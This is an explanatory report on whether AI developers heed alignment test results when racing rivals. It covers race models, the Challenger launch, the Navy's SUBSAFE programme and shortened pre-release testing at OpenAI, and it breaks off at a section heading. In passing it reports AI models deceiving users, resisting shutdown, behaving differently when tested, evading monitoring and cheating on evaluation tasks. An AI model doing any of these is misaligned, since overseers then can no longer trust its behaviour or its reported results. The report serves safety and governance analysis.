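# Do AI developers act on alignment test results when they are racing?

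## How a test result reaches a release decision, and why a race might stop it

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test for alignment before they release a model. They check whether the model deceives people, exceeds its permissions, resists correction or pursues goals nobody gave it. If it does, the company can launch anyway or spend weeks or months fixing the problem while competitors prepare their own launches.

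Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a company in a race will act on bad test results. Some expect race pressure, meaning what a company expects to lose to rival firms or countries by releasing late, to override those results. Others answer that a company also has a good deal to lose if its product misbehaves.

### What an alignment test measures

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. An alignment test measures what the model tends to do with its abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction. The paper, whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for alignment tests that check whether a model pursues long-term goals different from those its developer or user gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other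 AI systems against human interests.

Deception involves both capability and alignment. A model needs the capability to tell a believable lie and keep track of it, but whether it lies when the honest answer would put it at a disadvantage is a matter of alignment.

To test a model's alignment, a tester might give it a job at a made-up firm, with access to email and files, and design the task so that the quickest way to finish it breaks a rule. The tester runs many variations and counts the violations. Fixed scenarios like these are only part of current practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) also describes monitoring models during training and internal deployment (use inside the company), simulating deployment, and auditing models adversarially to stress-test their alignment. OpenAI concedes that each method has shortcomings.

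Alignment test results are harder to interpret than capability results. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it clearly has that ability. But a model that behaves well in an alignment test may have recognised that it was being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because the model may have behaved that way only because the scenario was contrived, as critics objected after the tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. People can therefore disagree in good faith about almost any alignment result, and a company in a hurry has a motive to dispute one that would delay a release.

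Yet a release depends more on these tests as models become more capable. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. Before releasing such a model, a developer needs very strong assurance that it will behave as intended, which alignment tests are supposed to provide.

### From the test team to the board

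The developer's own staff do much of the testing, since they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers can study the model through an interface the developer provides. External evaluators, such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models and can give an independent judgement. Testers often work on a snapshot, a version of the model saved during training, which may behave differently from the version customers get. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace internal testing, but suggested that these testers be independent of the teams building the model and report directly to the company's leaders.

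A company's safety framework states which test results require which safeguards before development or release can continue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company describes the tests and safeguards in a system card, a public document that usually appears on the day of release.

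A bad result therefore reaches the people in charge as advice, whereas a binding result would force a delay or a change even if they would rather launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, does contain a binding commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. But OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt is required, partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

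The thresholds in that document mostly describe what a model can do. Even those for loss of human control concern how well it works on its own and evades monitoring, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A finding that a new model lies more often than its predecessor would not cross any threshold by itself. Executives would weigh it against all their other concerns as part of the holistic judgement.

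### The worry about racing

Testing costs money. The new monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 added about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Testing also takes time, enough that Shevlane and colleagues suggested a compulsory minimum period for it, which makes sense only if companies might otherwise hurry. And the results can seem irrelevant to executives who doubt that any customer will ever put the model in the tester's strange scenario. A developer without competitors might accept these drawbacks, but one in a race loses sales with each week of testing, and so has a reason to shorten the tests, discount their results or skip them.

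The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably shorten the time the world has to work on alignment and draw resources away from safety research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. This is one person's opinion, and outsiders seldom get to observe the behaviour it predicts.

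How much a delay hurts a company depends partly on the company's own planning. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to firmly promise customers or investors that a certain model will appear on a certain date, and to have other useful projects ready for the computers if a training run has to pause. A company that ignores this advice may have to break promises or leave computers idle if it acts on a bad test result.

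### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

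A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε:

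- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the gain is ε*es*/µ.
- It also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if µ is at least *en*. If two fully hostile teams compete and µ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five such teams.

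When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. If the leader has a capability advantage of ∆ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − ∆. The runner-up gains by overtaking if *s* − ∆ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to ∆/*e*, so the winner is dangerous when its lead is narrow. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take larger risks.

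The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk in this model, and more teams usually do too. The exception arises when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because a weak and reckless team seldom wins against many rivals. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing only one's own capability is sometimes safer than knowing everyone's, but the reverse can be true when enmity and µ are both low.

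The model includes no tests, but each team already knows its exact chance of causing a disaster, which is more than it could learn from any alignment test. The teams still cut their precautions. If the model is right about incentives, better tests alone will not help much.

### What others have replied

The model assumes a single prize, one choice per team, a winner who takes everything, and a disaster that harms everyone equally. In the AI industry, by contrast, several firms sell comparable models at once, they release new ones every few months, and a failure may harm only a few customers.

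Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, objected to the assumption that the best performer wins for certain. They gave the weaker of two states some chance of winning by luck and varied how decisive a small lead was. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead was more decisive. When states knew each other's capability, they competed less if they were far apart but cut safety drastically if they were close. On balance, public knowledge of capability was less risky than private knowledge, except when small leads were highly decisive. Since the runner-up in today's AI market can keep selling, the 2013 figures probably overstate the pressure on an ordinary product launch.

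*To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a race over many rounds, in which unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but bear the risk themselves. A laboratory game suggests that bearing the risk only partly restores caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices raised a player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers traced unsafe play to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and concluded that appetite for risk alone could not explain it. The players had no company to lose, so the experiment shows a human tendency but gives little evidence of how strong it is among executives who do.

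Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, criticised the older model as static. In their model, two profit-maximising firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last. When it is high, only restraint can last, even though both firms act only for their shareholders. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

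*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, studies firms that can only stop for good. It quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. In the paper's model, a firm that sees at once when its rival stops has good reason to stop as well, but if the news arrives slowly, both can keep racing until disaster. This conflicts less with the 2013 result than it first appears to, because learning that a rival is nearly as good gives a firm a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival has stopped removes one.

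*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may fail even as a selfish strategy, because it makes the opponent more likely to race and because its advocates may overrate the prize. This challenges the payoffs those advocates assume when they treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious alignment fault. Its test detects 80% of such faults but also flags 30% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have the fault, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 are sound, and the test flags 270 of them. The test therefore flags 350 models, of which 80 have the fault, so after a bad result the chance that the model has the fault is about 23%.

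A more accurate test might give false alarms on only 5% of sound models. It would flag 80 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so 80 of the 125 flagged models, or 64%, would be faulty.

Suppose that a failure after launch would cost the company itself $500 million, and that delaying long enough to fix the fault would cost $200 million. After a bad result from the noisy test, the expected loss from launching is about 23% of $500 million, or about $114 million, so the company launches. After a bad result from the sharp test, the expected loss is $320 million, so the company delays. If a close rival then appears and the cost of delay doubles to $400 million, the company launches after a bad result from either test.

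The company would rather wait if the probability of failure is above the cost of delay divided by the cost of failure. That threshold was 40% before the rival appeared and 80% afterwards. With the other figures unchanged, a positive test result raises the probability to 40% if the test's false-alarm rate is below about 13%, but raising it to 80% requires a rate of roughly 2%. Race pressure therefore raises the standard of proof, which will be hard for an alignment test built on artificial scenarios to meet. Once neither result can change the decision, the company has no commercial reason to pay for the test.

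This calculation leaves out the public's losses. If a failure would also cost outsiders $2 billion, the total expected loss after a bad result from the noisy test is about $570 million, which is more than the delay costs even with the rival close behind. Someone who counted all the losses would hold the release in every case above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure and notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

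### How a result can fail to matter

A company that would rather launch than act on a test result can reach that decision in several ways, and few of them require anyone to say that competition took priority.

- The company does not run the test, or runs so little of it that nothing turns up. OpenAI's testing periods, which shrank from six months to days, raise this suspicion.
- The result comes too late. By release week the company has booked the launch, and staff may have been using the model internally for months. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argued for moving the checkpoint much earlier, with structured safety documents required before certain frontier training runs continue.
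- Executives overrule it. They read the result, accept it, and decide that the benefits of launching are greater.
- Someone explains it away. The scenario was unrealistic, the snapshot was an old one, or the behaviour was rare. Such explanations are sometimes correct, which makes this the hardest failure to identify from outside.
- Engineers train the behaviour away without curing its cause. The model learns to pass the test and keeps the tendency that the test detected. Shevlane and colleagues warned against this, asking that changes in training address the fundamental problem and not merely the scores.
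- The company changes the rule. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after one of its Astra models had neared a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, as Constantin reported. A rewrite can strengthen a rule as easily as weaken it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents important changes to a board committee and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days of making them.

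### Why a company might heed the result anyway

Reputation is the reason executives give most readily. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman insisted that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Such statements are easy to make, but they give journalists and employees something to hold the company to. OpenAI has since cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

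Developers also need to keep their customers. A business that lets a model handle its email and code will not renew the contract if the model deletes files or reports work that it never did. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter similarly told Stuart Armstrong that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. If so, some precautions would raise a team's score in the 2013 model. This argument is strong for faults that customers can see but weak for a model that successfully deceives them.

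Liability should also give developers a reason to act on bad test results, since courts can make a company pay for damage its product causes. But a claimant has to trace the harm to the model, and a company can't pay more than it has, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

Skilled researchers can also influence a developer by resigning and taking their knowledge to a competitor, or by warning the public. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's more cautious tone in September 2026 followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. The change also followed disclosures of security breaches by AI agents, so it is hard to know how much the resignations and warnings contributed.

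All four are reasons to think the company's own loss from a failure is higher than the $500 million in the worked example. If it is $1 billion, the expected loss after a bad result from the sharp test is $640 million, and the company holds the release even with the rival close behind. After a bad result from the noisy test, the expected loss is about $229 million, so it still launches.

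## The Challenger launch of 1986 and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

The best documented case of an organisation setting aside test evidence to keep to a schedule is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it in unusual cold on 28 January 1986, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, had advised against it the night before. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, published long extracts from the testimony of the engineers and managers involved, so outsiders can follow the decision almost hour by hour.

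### What the seals did and what the tests had shown

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. When the rocket fired, the pressure inside should have pushed the first ring into the gap and sealed it. The second ring was a backup. The Presidential Commission concluded that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

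Engineers had known about a weakness in the joint since 1977. In a test that year, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint bent open, although the design required it to close. An opening joint loosens the second ring just when it may be needed as a backup. Thiokol thought the effect was minor, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring backups and kept flying.

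The first burnt ring came back from a flight in November 1981. As more followed, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA approved flights on that margin of about 5%. Then a flight in April 1985 came back with a first ring that had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, which the calculation had not allowed for. Only the second ring had held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which barred flights until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. According to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight.

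The seals worked less well in the cold. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the main joints, leaving jet-black soot behind it. Thiokol then squeezed rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, as an opening joint would. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Thiokol expected the second ring to seal reliably only within the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. But shuttles had flown at 75°F and survived, so the bench test did not directly predict a failure, and people could argue about what it meant.

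### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood of Marshall advised alerting more senior managers. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, later confirmed that it was his decision not to.

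The main call between Utah, Alabama and Florida began at 8:45 p.m., without video. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly, and compared the effect to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, and Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F.

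Mulloy rejected the reasoning. By his own account, he objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first stood by the engineers, then asked for five minutes off the call.

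The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said the company had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

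At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Thiokol now called the temperature evidence inconclusive and relied on the margin for erosion and on the second ring, which Marshall had stopped counting as a full backup in 1982. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Three of the most senior officials responsible for the launch testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. One of them, the launch director, said NASA would not have launched if they had known.

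### How the burden of proof changed sides

In an ordinary review, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that on this night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the hardware was not ready. Lund described the same reversal and said he noticed it only days later: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight.

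Nobody ran a new test during the break. Mason recalled one argument as new, that rings with 0.125 inches cut out of them had still sealed in the laboratory, but those tests concerned damage, not cold. The evidence was as inconclusive at 11 as it had been at 8:45. Inconclusive evidence meant no launch under the usual rule but a launch under the reversed one. In the earlier worked example, a close rival raised the probability of failure needed to justify a delay to 80%, and requiring absolute proof of failure raises it to 100%.

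The engineers actually had a stronger case than they presented. That night, the managers compared only the flights on which seals had suffered damage, and these were scattered between 53°F and 75°F without an obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights:

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damage in a main joint |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
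| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect on damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 0.5 per cent. The forecast for Challenger's launch was more than 20 degrees colder than the coldest of those flights.

The Commission blamed commercial pressure for the reversal, finding that Thiokol's management overrode its engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had affected him much. Competition could also have pushed Thiokol towards caution, since Boisjoly had warned the company in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if the seals were not fixed soon. But losing the contract was a less immediate threat than NASA's displeasure during the call.

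### A gamble or a mistake?

After studying the original records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the Challenger launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She had started out with the simplest explanation, that the managers knew the danger and took a gamble. The shuttle programme depended on income from launching commercial satellites, and delays cost money. As she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

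Vaughan called the process behind the launch the normalisation of deviance. A ring unexpectedly comes back burnt, and engineers treat it as a new risk. They find a local cause, fix it, and calculate that the seal can tolerate the damage. The next few flights come back clean. When a slightly worse burn appears, the engineers compare it with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. Each step is reasonable, but after several years the shuttle is flying with a defect that no one would have accepted at the start. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable".

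In Vaughan's account, two features of NASA kept this going. Cost and schedule had become such a normal part of the work that nobody seriously considered grounding the shuttle for months of tests. Senior reviewers, responsible for a machine with 60 million parts, depended on summaries from the group whose judgement they were supposed to check.

She also read the teleconference differently. Thiokol's engineers rushed their charts to get a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and NASA found errors in the charts. The lines were muted during the break, so the engineers in Utah did not know that people at the other two sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch. When the call ended, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the seals but no disaster.

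The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because heavier penalties might deter someone who knowingly takes a dangerous risk but will not deter someone who sincerely believes the risk is acceptable.

Vaughan's account has weak points too. She argued that the managers broke no rules, but the Commission found that NASA required them to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, and they never reported this one. Some engineers also did not see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". Vaughan explains convincingly how the managers became comfortable with the defect, but she is less convincing on why they stayed comfortable after a warning like that.

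### The Navy's answer after the Thresher

The US Navy had learned a similar lesson two decades earlier. Its submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound "on a not-to-delay vessel basis", meaning that the testing could not hold up the submarine. They found 14% of those joints substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

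Within two months the Navy set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring the submarine back up if water gets in. The Navy must certify the design, materials, construction and testing of those parts before a submarine can operate without restrictions. The submarine needs one approval before sea trials and another after them.

Certification depends on records of each weld, inspection and pressure test, signed by the person who did the work. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the part, however good the work was. The people who want to sail therefore always bear the burden of proof. Under SUBSAFE, a manager could not treat missing data as a reason to go ahead, as a Thiokol manager could with the missing data about cold seals.

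The Navy also divides authority among three independent offices:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and presents the evidence for certification.
- The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow any exception to them.
- The safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the requirements.

Any of the three can halt certification until the others resolve its concern. Lund, by contrast, was responsible for the engineering judgement and also took part in the management decision that overruled it.

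Auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine before certification. They also periodically inspect the shipyards, contractors and Navy offices that do the work, including headquarters.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in October 2003 it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole difference, but a gap this large is hard to explain without it.

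The Navy's programme has also had lapses. A review in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", with staff starting to treat requirements as goals. This is close to what Vaughan described at NASA, but the Navy had auditors looking for this kind of complacency, and they found it before a certified submarine sank.

### NASA and the Navy compared

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office but gave it no direct authority over the shuttle programme. Safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got most of their funding from the projects they checked. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

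The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with SUBSAFE. Both had clear written requirements, but NASA's managers could waive theirs more easily. The shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety reviews, and its manager had to trade safety against cost and schedule. SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. The board concluded that an independent technical authority should be responsible for the safety requirements and any waivers, with a voice equal to the programme manager's.

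According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. The comparison with the Navy is based on separate evidence.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some proposals for AI resemble parts of SUBSAFE. Shevlane and colleagues proposed independent internal testers similar to the Navy's technical authority, but these testers would only report to the company's leaders, whereas the technical authority can stop certification. Like SUBSAFE, OpenAI's proposal to require structured safety documents before some training runs continue would make missing evidence a reason to stop.

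The comparison with AI is weakest in the test itself. Engineers can check whether a seal holds back gas, measure the damage in thousandths of an inch, and cool a seal to 31°F to see what happens. Alignment has no agreed unit or pass mark. If a model deceives its user in 2% of test scenarios, nobody can say whether that corresponds to a scorched seal or a burnt-through one. A model can also behave differently when it is being tested, which a seal does not. Thiokol's engineers lost the argument even with photographs and a physical measurement, so an alignment tester who has to prove that a model is unsafe is in a worse position.

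SUBSAFE also relies on requirements that engineers trust. A signed weld record is reassuring because decades of experience link good welds to submarines that don't flood. An AI company could keep equally strict records of which tests its staff ran, on which snapshot of the model, and what they found. Those records would show that the staff had done the work, but no comparable experience links good test results to good behaviour after release.

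The incentives also differ. The Navy operates the submarines it certifies, and many of the designers and senior managers go on the sea trials. If they approve a bad joint, they may be aboard when it fails. An AI company that releases a misaligned model passes much of the risk on to its customers and the public.

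## Testing time at OpenAI, from six months to days

Morton Thiokol's engineers had data from years of flights and bench tests when they argued for a delay, but AI testers may have only a few days with a new model before its launch. Short tests find fewer faults, so executives may never receive a bad result that they would have to act on or ignore. Since 2024, OpenAI's staff and outside testers have complained to reporters about short testing times. Most of their complaints concern capability tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but alignment tests have to fit into the same few days.

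### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date that company leaders had set. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three insiders who spoke to the newspaper.

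OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the testing team conceded that the timing was tight but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had booked human testers in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the representative and company leaders had also agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

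The week was only part of the testing. OpenAI says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, had snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. Many employees expected the model to pass, and the Post reported no danger that the hurried tests had missed.

Under the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, but the plan did not involve moving the launch date. The team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

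### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They had six months to test GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources blamed competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

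Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would probably have missed them, and OpenAI's leaders would have received a reassuring report even if no one had suppressed a finding.

The report also raised doubts about which versions of its models OpenAI was testing. To learn how much a model could help with a biological weapon, testers can train it further on specialised data. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also kept developing models after testers had worked on snapshots of them. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models.

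The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect public information on outside testers' access and spot-checked the results. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it did not state how long each of them had the model. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, well before the newspaper's report. These are some of the later figures:

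| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
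| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times went up and down, and Anthropic allowed no more time for its Claude models than OpenAI did for its own. Every period in the table is shorter than 20 working days, the appropriate minimum for most of these tests under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Whether automation makes up for the lost time

In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

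METR's procedure offers a way to check this answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It runs the model about 1,000 times on a fixed set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these runs would in theory take about one day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, choose the software that gives it tools, repair broken tasks and restart failed runs. Several people then review any run in which the model may have cheated.

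Human review can change the result a great deal. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that it had cheated on some tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. More automation would have produced them sooner but would not have resolved which one to believe.

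Tests that are short or use little compute can also understate what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million on a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

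Automation helps least when testers have to develop new experiments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for at most 12 days before Anthropic launched it in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and decided not to provide a formal assessment.

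OpenAI's answer is therefore reasonable for dangers its staff already know how to test for, since they can rerun an old test on each new model. It is much weaker for unfamiliar behaviour, which is what testers most need time to find.

### Days, shared connections and expensive flaws in 2026

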